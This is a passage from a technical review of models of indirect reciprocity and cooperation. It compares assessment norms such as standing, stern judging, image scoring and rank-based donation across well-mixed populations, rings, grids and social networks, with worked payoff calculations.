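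The last row does affect stability. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied variants of the leading eight that differ only in that row. In the standard model, the original strategy can invade each variant. Under simple standing, for example, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient becomes good whether it helps or refuses, so a gift would be wasted. Under L1 and L2, such a donor becomes good only if it helps. The variants cooperate almost as much as the originals, since two bad agents rarely meet when errors are rare. The variants also become stable if rare mutants sometimes judge recipients by the general reputation of the population instead of the recipients' own reputations.

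The match with L1 and L2 is closer than Whitaker and colleagues realised. With only two score levels, their version of standing would be L1's assessment rule, and their version of judging would be L2's. (Neither would be the simple standing or stern judging of the earlier tables.) Both of their successful combinations are therefore many-level versions of norms that theorists already knew to be stable.

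This also means that the contest favoured rank-based donation. Observers enforce most of that strategy when they compare scores and penalise anyone who refuses to give to someone of equal or higher reputation. Under judging, they enforce all of it, because they also penalise gifts to recipients with a lower reputation than the donor. A fairer contest would give each strategy an assessment rule designed for it.

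Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, in effect ran that contest with two reputations, good and bad. They paired all 16 donor choice rules with 65,536 assessment rules, including ones that take into account what both players did. They call a pair of rules consistent if observers approve of a player exactly when that player follows the choice rule, provided the other player follows it too. Every pair that was both highly stable and highly cooperative was consistent, and under its choice rule good agents help good agents and refuse bad ones.

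In-group bias by reputation passes this test, while the feudal rule fails because good donors refuse good recipients. But even with an assessment rule designed for it, in-group bias is less robust than rank-based donation. Peña and colleagues find that when errors are very rare, other strategies can invade it if 2R < T + P, where R is the payoff when both agents help, T the payoff for refusing an agent that helps, and P the payoff when both refuse. In the donation game these are b − c, b and 0, so in-group bias needs b to be at least 2c, while rank-based donation needs only b > c. The difference arises because bad donors under in-group bias regain a good reputation by refusing good recipients, which makes a bad reputation less of a disadvantage.

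Peña and colleagues call rank-based donation the "contrite discriminator", because a bad agent makes amends by helping anyone. With a consistent assessment rule and very rare errors, it is the only highly cooperative strategy that resists every rare mutant in all the two-player dilemmas they study. It beats the ordinary discriminator in some snowdrift games, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate. This advantage requires two rounds of cooperating with a defector to give a higher total payoff than one round of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection. In the donation game that would mean −2c > b − c, which is impossible, so the reason to prefer rank-based donation to ordinary discrimination comes from other games.

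### Dividing the population into groups

In another set of simulations, Whitaker and colleagues divided the 100 agents into two to five groups of equal or nearly equal size. Donors met only members of their own group. Offspring copied a strategy from their own group with probability p and from the whole population otherwise. In both cases, they were more likely to copy agents with higher payoffs. Errors of both kinds occurred at a rate of 2.5%. The ratio c/b was 0.1 under image scoring and 0.85 under standing.

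Under image scoring, cooperation increased with the number of groups and with p, but it dropped sharply when p reached 1 and the groups were completely isolated. The drop was largest in the smallest groups. Under standing, dividing the population increased cooperation slightly at best, and complete isolation again reduced it.

Chance has more influence in small groups. With only eight strategies, one that doesn't cooperate can easily take over a group of 20. If the groups are isolated, cooperation can then return only through mutation, and a group of 20 has one mutant every five generations on average. At p = 0.95, about one agent in each group per generation takes its strategy from the whole population. That strategy probably comes from a group that cooperates, because agents in those groups earn more.

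Whitaker and colleagues add that a few rank-based donors are then enough to take over from defectors. This result fits standing better than image scoring, under which small minorities failed in their own tests. The lower cost helps, but a group of 20 would still need about four rank-based donors before they earned more than defectors, by the calculation used above for 10 donors among 90 defectors. A single rank-based donor would usually fail, so several would have to arrive close together or multiply by luck.

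The design separates local interaction from local imitation. Once the population is divided, interaction is always local, while p controls how local imitation is. Mostly local imitation helped under image scoring, which agrees with Righi and colleagues' finding that local evolution favours cooperation. But the benefit disappeared when strategies could not spread between groups at all.

Murase and Hilbe tested the effect of groups with a far larger set of competing norms, which included all 2,080 distinct norms of up to third order. Agents judged each other privately. In a well-mixed population of 50, agents cooperated less than 20% of the time. With many groups of 50, in which agents usually copied members of their own group and only occasionally outsiders, almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates.

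The most successful norm was often L1, which combines rank-based donation with the two-level form of Whitaker and colleagues' standing. Rank-based donation can therefore succeed even against discriminators. However, a variant of L1 that uses the discriminator's choice rule, under which bad donors refuse bad recipients, spread alongside it. Both norms use the same assessment rule, which probably explains more of their success than the choice rule does.

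L2 was rare in these groups, although it is the only one of the leading eight that Peña and colleagues found stable in every dilemma. They assume public assessment, so everyone agrees about reputations, whereas people in these groups can disagree. Under L2, a good donor that helps a bad recipient becomes bad, so observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor. Under L1, these observers would all approve of the gift.

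Whitaker and colleagues' 2018 model had five subpopulations. Rank-based donation dominated again, even though agents also evolved prejudice against other groups.

### Comparing payoffs instead of reputations

*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) places agents on networks, but they compare payoffs rather than reputations. Every agent is an unconditional cooperator or a defector, and none chooses its recipients. Comparison affects only reproduction, where an agent's success depends on its own payoff plus λ times its neighbours' average payoff. Higher payoffs among its neighbours increase an agent's success if λ is positive and reduce it if λ is negative.

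The model extends the b/c > k rule. For a large network without triangles, in which everyone has k neighbours and the same λ, their general formula simplifies to

b/c > (k + λ)/(1 + λ), for λ above −1.

With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 if λ = 0, falls to 3 if λ = 0.5 and rises to 7 if λ = −0.5. In the earlier example with b/c = 5 and eight neighbours, cooperation would succeed if λ were above 0.75. Cooperators raise their neighbours' payoffs, so they gain an advantage when those payoffs count towards their own success.

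In networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, even one agent that compares payoffs can shift the threshold, and the shift grows roughly in proportion to that agent's number of neighbours. Xiong and colleagues also find that the average λ is not enough to predict the threshold when agents differ.

None of this is evidence for or against rank-based donation on networks, because a player with a high payoff can have a low reputation. A defector surrounded by unconditional cooperators, for example, has the highest payoff in its neighbourhood but would have the worst reputation. It would receive donations if donors gave to those with higher payoffs, but not if they gave to those with higher reputations.

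## Simulations of assessment rules on rings and square grids

Sasaki and colleagues simulated indirect reciprocity on the ring of 400 described earlier. Each agent was an unconditional cooperator, a defector or a discriminator, which checks a neighbour's reputation before deciding whether to give. All the discriminators in a run used the same assessment rule.

Each run lasted 500 generations of 50 periods. In each period, every agent was a donor once, with a random neighbour as recipient. Agents did the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time, whether they meant to help or to refuse, and observers misjudged 1% of acts. Everyone began each generation with a good reputation. At the end of the generation, each agent compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's and was likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had earned more. One agent in a hundred then switched to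 a random strategy.

Small advantages mattered a great deal because payoffs added up over 50 periods. When a neighbour had earned 5 points more than an agent, the agent copied it over 99% of the time. The b/c > k rule therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes weak selection.

The paper's table of assessment rules is correct and agrees with the definitions in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026). It is a better guide to the rules than the text, which wrongly states that donors turn bad under simple standing when they refuse to help a bad recipient, and which garbles the definition of a discriminator.

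### What discriminators add

Without discriminators, the ring sustained almost no cooperation at any k, because agents copied by pairwise comparison. At k = 2, for example, the last cooperator in a block and the first defector beyond it each receive b/2 per period from a cooperating neighbour, but only the cooperator loses c, so the defector earns more.

If discriminators that use simple standing replace the cooperators, the last discriminator still receives b/2 from the one behind it, but it gives only to that neighbour, so it loses c/2. The defector receives nothing once it has a bad reputation, so discriminators spread whenever b exceeds c.

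Discriminators need a larger b relative to c when everyone meets everyone. If discriminators, defectors and unconditional cooperators each make up a third of the population, discriminators exchange help with two thirds of it and earn (2/3)(b − c), while defectors receive help only from the unconditional cooperators and earn b/3. Discriminators then do better than defectors only if b is more than 2c.

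Sasaki and colleagues write that stern judging and simple standing need a larger benefit as k falls, but they also write that sparse networks favour cooperation more than dense ones. These statements contradict each other, and the calculation supports the second.

### How much discriminators give under each rule

Discriminators can take over a population and still give little. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and assessment is public. A donor that meets a good recipient ends up with a good reputation 98% of the time. If the recipient is bad, the chance is 99% under simple standing, 98% under stern judging, 2% under image scoring and 1% under shunning. If x is this second chance, the long-run share h of good reputations satisfies

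h = 0.98h + x(1 − h).

The table sets the resulting shares, which are not in the paper, beside the cooperation rates in the simulations with 50 periods per generation.

| Assessment rule | Good reputations if all discriminate, public | Cooperation in simulations, public | Cooperation in simulations, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 98% | Almost complete if b is large enough | Almost the same |
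| Stern judging | 98% | Almost complete if b is large enough | Almost complete if b is large and k small, otherwise none |
| Image scoring | 50% | At most about 80% | Almost the same |
| Shunning | 34% | At most 60% | At most 20% |

The number of neighbours doesn't appear in the equation because every agent is equally likely to be a recipient. This fits another ring result, in which only discriminators and defectors competed under image scoring. The discriminators took over, and cooperation was at an intermediate level that did not depend on k.

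Shunning did better than 34% in the simulations partly because a generation was short. Reputations start out good and deteriorate slowly, so by the same equation an average of 68% are good over the first 50 periods, but only 36% over 1,000. Sasaki and colleagues repeated the simulations with 1,000 periods per generation, and these long runs are the better guide to where each rule leads. (They give the benefit in these runs as 5 in the text and 15 in a caption.)

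### Cycles under image scoring

Image scoring was the only rule under which cooperation exceeded the level that a population made up entirely of discriminators could achieve. Discriminators made up less than half the population in this case. In a repeating cycle, discriminators replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced discriminators, and defectors replaced unconditional cooperators.

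Cooperators can replace discriminators because of the scoring dilemma. In a large population of discriminators with b = 5 and c = 1, half of all reputations are bad in the long run, so a discriminator earns about 2 per period. An unconditional cooperator almost always has a good reputation and earns nearly 4. But cooperators can't resist invasion by defectors.

Nowak and Sigmund saw much the same succession in a well-mixed population, which went through each stage as a whole. On the ring, defectors may be overrunning cooperators in one stretch while discriminators drive out defectors in another, so the population as a whole keeps cooperating.

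In the long runs with public assessment, cooperation under image scoring peaked at a k of about 64, where each agent deals with about a sixth of the population, and fell to zero as k rose further. It probably fell because no stretch of a denser network is separate enough for discriminators to survive there while defectors take over elsewhere. Under private assessment, cooperation peaked at a smaller k.

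At k = 2, all four rules produced similar cycles. With more neighbours, simple standing gave different results from image scoring. Unconditional cooperators sometimes replaced clusters of discriminators, but defectors did not. The population remained a mixture of discriminators and cooperators, and its members nearly always helped.

### Why private mistakes split people under stern judging

Under private assessment, discriminators on the ring eventually thought well of about 100% of other discriminators under simple standing, 0% under shunning and 50% under stern judging.

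These figures follow from what happens when two observers disagree about a recipient. Under simple standing, they agree about the donor if the donor helps, because both approve. Under shunning, they agree if the donor refuses, because both disapprove. Under stern judging, exactly one of them approves whatever the donor does, so they always disagree about the donor too.

Stern judging eventually divides the discriminators into two camps. Members of each camp think well of each other and badly of everyone in the other camp. The division persists because, when a member of one camp refuses to help a member of the other, the refuser's camp sees a justified defection and the other camp sees an attack on a good person, which confirms both camps' opinions.

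The camps end up about equal in size. Sasaki and colleagues find this plausible because mistakes favour neither side. There are also far more ways to divide 400 agents roughly in half than to put nearly all of them in one camp, so random mistakes tend to lead towards an even split. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) finds the same 50%, whatever the error rates, in a model where opinions can take any value between good and bad.

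Cooperation collapses when discriminators split evenly into two camps, because defectors then earn more. A discriminator exchanges help only with its own camp, so with b = 5 and c = 1 it earns half of b − c, or 2 per period. A defector refuses everyone, but half the observers dislike any given recipient and approve of the refusal, so the defector receives help half the time and earns 2.5.

In the long private runs, stern judging led to almost no cooperation except at k = 2, where the level was intermediate. Shunning also failed everywhere except at k = 2. This exception may be due more to direct than to indirect reciprocity. Agents always consider themselves good, so under any of the four rules they judge a neighbour bad if it refuses to help them and good if it helps them. With only two neighbours, an agent sees enough of these acts to recognise a neighbour that defects, without having to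 agree with anyone about third parties.

### When everyone is a neighbour

At k = 400 the ring becomes a well-mixed population, so its results should match the theory, and with public assessment they do. Discriminators took over under every rule except image scoring, as the stability conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues predict. Only simple standing and stern judging led to high cooperation.

The theory requires a smaller benefit than the simulations because it concerns discriminators that are already established. With the ring's error rates, the same kind of stability condition shows that established discriminators under stern judging resist defectors once b exceeds about 1.04c. In the simulations, discriminators start as a third of the population and need a benefit of about 2c to outperform defectors.

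Under private assessment, simple standing sustained full cooperation even at k = 400. This does not contradict Murase and Hilbe's proof that no cooperative norm is stable when opinions are independent, because opinions on the ring are far from independent. All agents see every act and misjudge only 1% of them, so they nearly always agree. The proof also does not rule out lasting mixtures of strategies, and the population under simple standing contained both unconditional cooperators and discriminators.

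Raising k on the ring changes both whom agents play with and whom they copy, so the study can't show which change causes the decline under image scoring. Information is global throughout, and Sasaki and colleagues leave local spread of information to later work. *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025) uses a different game, but it suggests that local spread could matter a great deal. Its cooperators did badly when gossip spread through local contacts, because they could not tell who the defectors were.

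### A square grid with memory

Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, moved the same three strategies and four rules to a grid of 50 by 50 cells with eight neighbours each. Their discriminators judge a recipient by its last five acts instead of only the latest. They give a good act 1 point and a bad act 0, and calculate

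score = 0.165 × latest act + 0.835 × average of the last five acts.

The weight of 0.165 comes from an experiment with people. A discriminator helps if the score is above a threshold that the paper calls intolerance.

Suppose an agent helped a cooperator, refused a cooperator, helped a defector, refused a defector and finally helped a cooperator. Its score depends on the assessment rule.

| Assessment rule | Good acts out of five | Score |
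|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 2 | 0.50 |
| Stern judging | 3 | 0.67 |
| Image scoring | 3 | 0.67 |
| Simple standing | 4 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 0.6, discriminators would refuse this agent under shunning and help it under the other rules.

This model tests indirect reciprocity in the strict sense because reputation determines whether a donor helps. Agents make no mistakes about what others did, so the problem that undermined stern judging on the ring is absent. Stern judging still did worst again, by a wide margin. Under this rule, agents cooperated only if the benefit was at least nine times the cost and the threshold was low.

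Xia and colleagues note that this differs from earlier work, which had neither memory nor a threshold. It may matter as much that observers in this version of stern judging consider whether the recipient helped somebody in its last act, rather than whether it has a good reputation, as in the usual version.

Suppose Ben refuses to help a defector, which counts as good. Cleo sees Ben's high score and helps him. But Ben's last act was a refusal, so observers treat him as a defector and mark Cleo down for helping him. Discriminators can thus lose points by following their own rule. In Peña and colleagues' terms, the choice rule and the assessment rule are inconsistent.

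Defectors also benefit from this version of the rule. If C is the share of helpful acts, an unconditional cooperator's average score under stern judging is C, because it gains a point only when it helps someone who has just helped. A defector's average score is 1 − C, because it gains a point whenever it refuses someone who has just refused. Once fewer than half of all acts are helpful, defectors have a higher average score than unconditional cooperators.

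A low threshold favoured cooperation under image scoring and shunning because discriminators could then forgive each other's refusals. Under simple standing, however, a high threshold was better because defectors could also earn points by refusing other defectors, and the high threshold stopped discriminators from helping them.

Xia and colleagues also analysed a well-mixed population without neighbours, where each strategy starts with a third of the population. Discriminators help each other on average if the threshold is below about 0.5 under image scoring or 0.15 under shunning. Under simple standing, they refuse defectors if the threshold is above about 0.41. When the condition for a given rule holds, discriminators outperform defectors if b exceeds 2c, as in the calculation for the ring.

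These predictions match most of the pattern on the grid, so most of that pattern comes from the rules and not from local interaction. The grid makes a clear difference when discriminators are so tolerant that they help almost everyone, as they do under stern judging with a low threshold. Defectors would then win in a well-mixed population whatever the benefit, but clusters of helpers can survive on the grid if the benefit is very large.

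### Reputation that changes the stakes or the copying

In many recent grid models, reputation changes how much a game is worth or which neighbour an agent copies. The agents are unconditional cooperators or defectors, so they do not check a recipient's reputation before acting.

Two of these models let the stakes vary between pairs of neighbours. They come from *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Two others use a public goods game, in which each member of a group may pay 1 into a pot, the pot is multiplied by r, and all members share it. These models come from *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Performance appraisal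 promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Grid | What reputation affects | Cooperation on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 50 × 50, eight neighbours | The decision to help | Depends on the rule and the threshold, lowest under stern judging |
| Yue and colleagues | 2,500 agents | The stakes and the copying | Drops sharply once payoffs make up about 40% of fitness |
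| Zhang and colleagues | 1,600 agents, four neighbours | The copying | Complete once the two possible benefits differ by more than 1.6 |
| He and colleagues | 50 × 50, four neighbours | The stakes and the copying | High even at a base multiplier of 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 50 × 50 | The copying | Begins at r = 2.0 instead of 3.4 when 40% of the pot depends on performance |

Only the model in the first row tests indirect reciprocity in the strict sense. In the other four, donors cannot refuse a known defector, so these models test other ways a community might reward good reputations.

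In the model of Yue and colleagues, agents count as reputable if their reputation is above the current average. Two reputable neighbours play a game in which cooperation is worth more the higher their reputations are. Two neighbours of low reputation play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and a mixed pair plays the more valuable game with probability p. When an agent decides whom to copy, it compares

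fitness = m × payoff + (1 − m) × reputation.

Cooperating raises an agent's reputation and defecting lowers it, so if m is small, agents copy cooperators mainly because they cooperate, even when defectors earn more. Cooperation is unsurprising in that case. The 40% figure is only a rough guide because the limit depends on p. With p = 0.9, cooperators still dominated when payoffs made up at least half of fitness.

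The more valuable game also removes much of the temptation to defect. Reputations range from 0 to 2, and cooperating costs 1. If two agents both have a reputation of 1, each earns 0 when both cooperate, while an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 0.5. If both have a reputation of 2, each earns 1 when both cooperate, and defecting against a cooperator also earns 1, so defection has no advantage.

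Stakes matter even more in the model of Zhang and colleagues, which uses the donation game. A gift between two neighbours is worth b₀ if both cooperated in the previous round, and a smaller b₁ otherwise. The giver loses c. Suppose that b₀ = 6, b₁ = 3 and c = 1, and that a single defector has four cooperating neighbours. The defector earns 4 × 3 = 12 per round. Each cooperator next to it earns 5 from each of its three other neighbours and loses 1 to the defector, for a total of 14. If every gift were worth 6, the defector would earn 24. The cooperators earn more because defection lowers the value of gifts in the defector's own games, and reputation plays no part in this.

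In that model, an agent's reputation rises when its neighbours cooperate and falls when they don't, regardless of what the agent itself does. A defector surrounded by cooperators therefore gains reputation as fast as anyone. When agents decide whether to copy a neighbour, reputation has a weight of 20% and payoffs have the rest. Giving reputation more weight raised cooperation, but Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between b₀ and b₁ had a much larger effect. With benefits of 2.5 and 1.1, cooperators took over in 938 of 1,000 runs and defectors in 62. Raising the larger benefit to 2.8 reduced the number of runs in which defectors took over to 2.

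### When a good neighbourhood makes a good name

He and colleagues also let neighbours influence an agent's reputation, which ranges from 0 to 100. In their main example, an agent's new reputation is the average of its own previous reputation and its neighbours' mean reputation, plus 5 if it cooperates or minus 5 if it defects.

A player's reputation therefore reflects its neighbourhood more than its own behaviour. A lone defector whose four neighbours all have a reputation of 100 settles at a reputation of 90, the solution of R = 0.5R + 50 − 5. A lone cooperator among neighbours with a reputation of 0 gets no higher than 10. If donors used these reputations to decide whom to help, they would help the defector and refuse the cooperator.

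Here, reputations instead change the return on contributions. Each agent organises a game with its four neighbours, and a reputable organiser raises the multiplier for the whole group, from 2 up to 4 in the example. A member that contributes 1 gets back 0.4 at a multiplier of 2 and 0.8 at a multiplier of 4, so its loss falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Agents also prefer to copy reputable neighbours, though they compare payoffs before switching.

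Cooperation in this example nearly collapsed within ten steps, but a few compact clusters of cooperators survived and had spread across most of the grid by step 500. With a base multiplier of 2, defectors took over when He and colleagues stopped reputation from affecting the multiplier, even though agents still preferred to copy reputable neighbours. Cooperation also collapsed when agents' own acts no longer changed their reputations.

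### Paying contributors directly

Li and colleagues split one part of the pot equally among all members. Each member's share of the rest depends on a score that reflects whether the member cooperated in the current round and how its neighbours' groups behaved. A member's scores add up over time to its reputation, and agents are more likely to copy a successful agent if it has a good reputation.

In a group of five with one defector, a multiplier of 3 and 40% of the pot reserved for performance, the defector has the lowest score and gets none of the reserved part. The four cooperators receive an average of 1.2 each from it, more than the 1 they each contributed. In total, the cooperators earn a net average of about 1.64 each and the defector earns 1.44. With equal shares, the cooperators would earn 1.4 each and the defector 2.4.

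The simulations roughly separate the effects of performance-based rewards and reputation. When all members shared the pot equally but reputation affected copying, cooperation appeared only above r = 3.4. When half the pot depended on performance and reputation had no effect, cooperation appeared above r = 2.7. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding current performance, which requires no record of past behaviour.

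The same approach has spread to other settings. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) adjusts the payoffs of computers that are arranged on a grid and improve their models together. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), reputation affects how much learning agents experiment.

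### Replacing some neighbours with distant agents

All four models also ran on small-world networks, in which some links lead to distant agents instead of neighbours. The effect of these links varied. In the model of Li and colleagues, with r = 3 and 10% of the pot reserved for performance, cooperation survived on the grid but failed on the small-world network. With 30% reserved, cooperators took over on both. In the model of He and colleagues, distant links slowed the growth of cooperative clusters when the multiplier was low, but cooperation usually ended slightly higher.

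In the model of Yue and colleagues, cooperation collapsed once payoffs made up about 25% of fitness on the small-world network, compared with 40% on the grid. But agents on the small-world network had ten neighbours on average, so the difference may be due to the number of neighbours as well as their distance. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because agents had four neighbours on average in both networks. Cooperation became complete in both once the two benefits differed by more than 1.6.

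## Simulations of local information on social networks

Agents on the ring played only with neighbours but knew everyone's reputation. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, the paper by Podder, Righi and Takács discussed earlier, agents can instead play with anyone, while information and imitation can each be local or global.

The main simulations have 300 agents on a random network, where any two agents have a 3.8% chance of being linked, so each has about 11 neighbours. Random pairs from the whole population play a game in which each can give the other a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1. A time-step consists of about 100 games, so an agent plays about two games every three time-steps. Agents may then change strategy.

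When reputation is local, each neighbour of an agent sees the agent's latest act with probability δ and otherwise keeps its old opinion. Before a game, each player asks one of the other player's neighbours, chosen at random, for its opinion of that player. Players may not use their own experience, so direct reciprocity can't explain any of the cooperation, whereas on the ring it could. When reputation is global, everyone knows every agent's reputation.

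Under local imitation, an agent copies the neighbour who earned most in that time-step, usually with a probability of 10%. Under global imitation, agents compare the average payoffs of the two strategies across the population and may switch to the one that earned more.

Each run starts with everyone following one of the leading eight norms, and about once every ten time-steps a random agent turns into a defector. If neighbours see every act and make no mistakes, all eight norms keep cooperation very high, whether reputation and imitation are both local, both global, or one of each, but differences appear when information is scarce or wrong.

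### When two agents with bad reputations meet

Podder and colleagues sort the eight norms into three groups by what happens when donor and recipient both have bad reputations. They number the groups I, II and III, but the table gives them descriptive names.

| Group | What the bad donor does | Its reputation if it helps | Its reputation if it refuses | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based (I) | Helps | Good | Bad | L1 and L2 |
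| Lenient (II) | Refuses | Good or bad, depending on the norm | Good | Four, including simple standing and stern judging |
| Strict (III) | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Two |

The lenient norms were generally the weakest, because they let defectors restore each other's reputations. Suppose nearly everyone is a defector and observers make no mistakes. Under a lenient norm, a defector becomes good when it refuses a bad partner and bad when it refuses a good one, so in the long run half the defectors have good reputations, and anyone who follows the norm will help them. Under the rank-based and strict norms, a defector that has refused a good partner stays bad, because only helping could restore its reputation.

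Lenient norms had the same weakness in the simulations. In runs with no new defectors, they lost to defectors once defectors were somewhere between 25% and 50% of the starting population under global imitation, or between 40% and 70% under local imitation. Rank-based and strict norms usually took over even when defectors began as a very large majority.

This ranking differs from the one on the ring, where simple standing did best. The ring simulations included no rank-based or strict norms, and their agents saw every act.

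### How often neighbours need to know

The table shows how much agents cooperated at different values of δ when reputation was local.

| Chance that a neighbour sees an act (δ) | Rank-based norms | Lenient norms | Strict norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.2 | Little or none | Little or none | About 50% |
| 0.3 | High | Low with global imitation, none with local | High |
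| 0.4 or more | High | High | High |

Under lenient norms with global imitation, cooperation rose steeply between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.4. Above 0.4, better information made little further difference for any group.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why the threshold lies in this region. An agent gets a chance to change strategy about once every ten time-steps, and plays six or seven games in that time. A given neighbour takes 1/δ games on average to see a new defector refuse somebody. At δ = 0.4 that is two and a half games, but at δ = 0.1 it is ten, so others may copy the defector before its neighbours can warn anyone.

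The threshold should therefore depend on both δ and how fast agents copy each other. Faster copying did favour defectors in the simulations, and strict norms withstood it best.

Podder and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes by setting δ at 0.6 and varying the chance that a neighbour misread what it saw. Under the rank-based norms, cooperation was less robust if either reputation or imitation was local. Under the lenient norms, local reputation harmed cooperation when imitation was global. Only the strict norms gained much from making both local. The general finding that local reputation doesn't hinder cooperation is therefore most reliable when neighbours report accurately. Two people who ask different neighbours may also hear different things. Gossip reduces this kind of disagreement in the model of Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin.

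The psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran another simulation, in which agents exchanged gossip with neighbours. There too, cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate (Stanford University, 2024).

### What local imitation adds

Local imitation helped the strict norms most. When δ was between 0.05 and 0.25, it raised cooperation by up to 40 percentage points compared with global imitation. Under the other norms, it made little difference at most values of δ. However, it reduced cooperation when δ was between 0.14 and 0.30 for the rank-based norms and between 0.18 and 0.38 for the lenient ones.

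Podder and colleagues attribute the benefit to how defection spreads. Under local imitation, only a successful defector's neighbours can copy it, whereas under global imitation the whole population can respond at once. Global imitation also gives a defector that everybody refuses to help no reason to switch when defectors do well on average. Under local imitation, that defector sees its neighbours earning more and copies them.

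However, copying the most successful neighbour can reward luck. A defector that gets help once earns 2, while an agent that cooperates needs two games with helpful partners to earn as much. Since agents play less than one game per time-step on average, a defector that finds one badly informed partner will often be among the top earners in its neighbourhood. Under rank-based norms, a defector can also get help from agents trying to recover their own good reputations.

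Local and global imitation differ in their copying rules as well as in how much of the population they cover, which complicates the comparison. Local imitation copies the best individual, while global imitation compares averages. When every agent is linked to every other, local imitation also covers the whole population, so only the copying rule differs. In that case, under lenient norms, agents cooperated 60% to 65% of the time with local imitation and around 95% with global imitation. The copying rule can therefore explain a large part of the difference between the two.

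Two more results limit the case for local imitation. When several defectors appeared in every time-step, instead of one every ten time-steps, all three groups of norms collapsed sooner under local imitation than under global imitation. In larger populations, cooperation stayed stable under local imitation, up to at least 800 agents, but declined under global imitation. It declined partly because the number of games per time-step stayed at about 100 regardless of population size, so agents in larger populations played fewer games before they compared payoffs.

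The shape of the network had little effect on cooperation as long as information was complete. On small-world networks, agents cooperated more than 98% of the time under every norm and every combination of local and global rules.

### Unconditional cooperators under local imitation

The main tests ask only whether defectors can invade. This leaves out the other threat to discriminators, unconditional cooperators.

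Podder and colleagues tested them separately. Under global imitation, unconditional cooperators disappeared. Under local imitation, they made up about half the population after 2,000 time-steps, which the paper describes as an equilibrium, but nearly all of it after 20,000.

The first figure is probably not an equilibrium. One agent turned into an unconditional cooperator every ten time-steps, and none turned back except by copying. If copying favoured neither strategy, the share still following the norm would be

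(1 − 0.1/300)^t

after t time-steps. This is 51% at t = 2,000 and 0.1% at t = 20,000, close to what the simulations found. When the runs started with equal numbers of each strategy and no mutations, the shares hardly changed.

Local imitation seems to give unconditional cooperators no advantage, but it doesn't remove them. Nearly everyone is cooperating, so they earn about as much as their neighbours, and they accumulate. No run included both unconditional cooperators and defectors. If half the population helps everyone, a defector will receive help half the time, however well its neighbours report on it. The norm may then be much easier to invade than it appears in the main tests.

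### Information from shared contacts

People might rely on someone they both know instead of asking anyone who knows the other player. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared the two approaches on a random network of 240 agents with about 24 neighbours each. Interaction is also local, as agents play a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours in every period. They then sometimes copy the neighbour with the highest average payoff. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

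Suppose Cleo is about to play against Ann. Under connected reciprocity, she picks a contact they share, such as Ben, and treats Ann as Ann last treated Ben. Under unconnected reciprocity, she does the same with any of Ann's contacts, who may be a stranger to Cleo. Both strategies resemble image scoring with a memory of one act, because they ignore whether the contact deserved the treatment Ann gave them.

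Agents using connected reciprocity have much less information. On this network, each agent has about 24 contacts, and two linked agents share between two and three of them on average. Yet connected reciprocity usually won when it competed with unconnected reciprocity, unconditional cooperators, defectors and a version of stern judging. It often won even when more agents started with unconnected reciprocity.

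Righi and Takács attribute this to the consequences of each act within a closed triangle. If Ann defects against Ben, Cleo may defect against Ann in the next period, and Ben plays with both of them. The consequences of an act therefore reach the people involved within a step or two. Under unconnected reciprocity, Cleo may punish Ann on behalf of someone Cleo will never meet. That person can't reward Cleo and can exploit Ann without any response from Cleo.

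Unconnected reciprocity can still support cooperation, and its weakness showed mainly in competition. When half the agents started with it and nobody used connected reciprocity, the population reached full cooperation.

Tit-for-tat beat both strategies almost every time when agents remembered perfectly how each neighbour had treated them. This was also true in larger populations, but when memory was imperfect, connected reciprocity prevailed. Righi and Takács conclude that people need information from others more because they forget than because populations are large. With imperfect memory, however, agents ended up cooperating either about half the time or not at all, so a strategy could succeed without producing much cooperation.

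One reason may be that connected reciprocity copies defection as faithfully as cooperation. If everyone uses it, the share of cooperative acts will stay about the same from one period to the next. Agents with nothing to observe cooperate half the time, so a population may stay near 50% cooperation.

Forgiveness can raise this level. In another set of runs, an agent that saw a defection sometimes checked a second act and responded to that instead. If it does so with probability P, and if acts are unrelated to each other, the share of cooperation becomes

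x + P × x(1 − x).

With x = 0.5 and P = 0.1, it rises to 52.5% in one period and keeps growing. Unconditional defectors gain nothing, because anyone who looks a second time sees another defection. Moderate forgiveness increased cooperation in the simulations, but too much reduced it again.

### Why stern judging died out

Stern judging disappeared in every simulation. Righi and Takács suggest that complex strategies are weak when interactions are local, but their version of the rule has a more specific problem: whether an agent counts as good depends on how it last treated another agent, instead of on a reputation that everyone shares.

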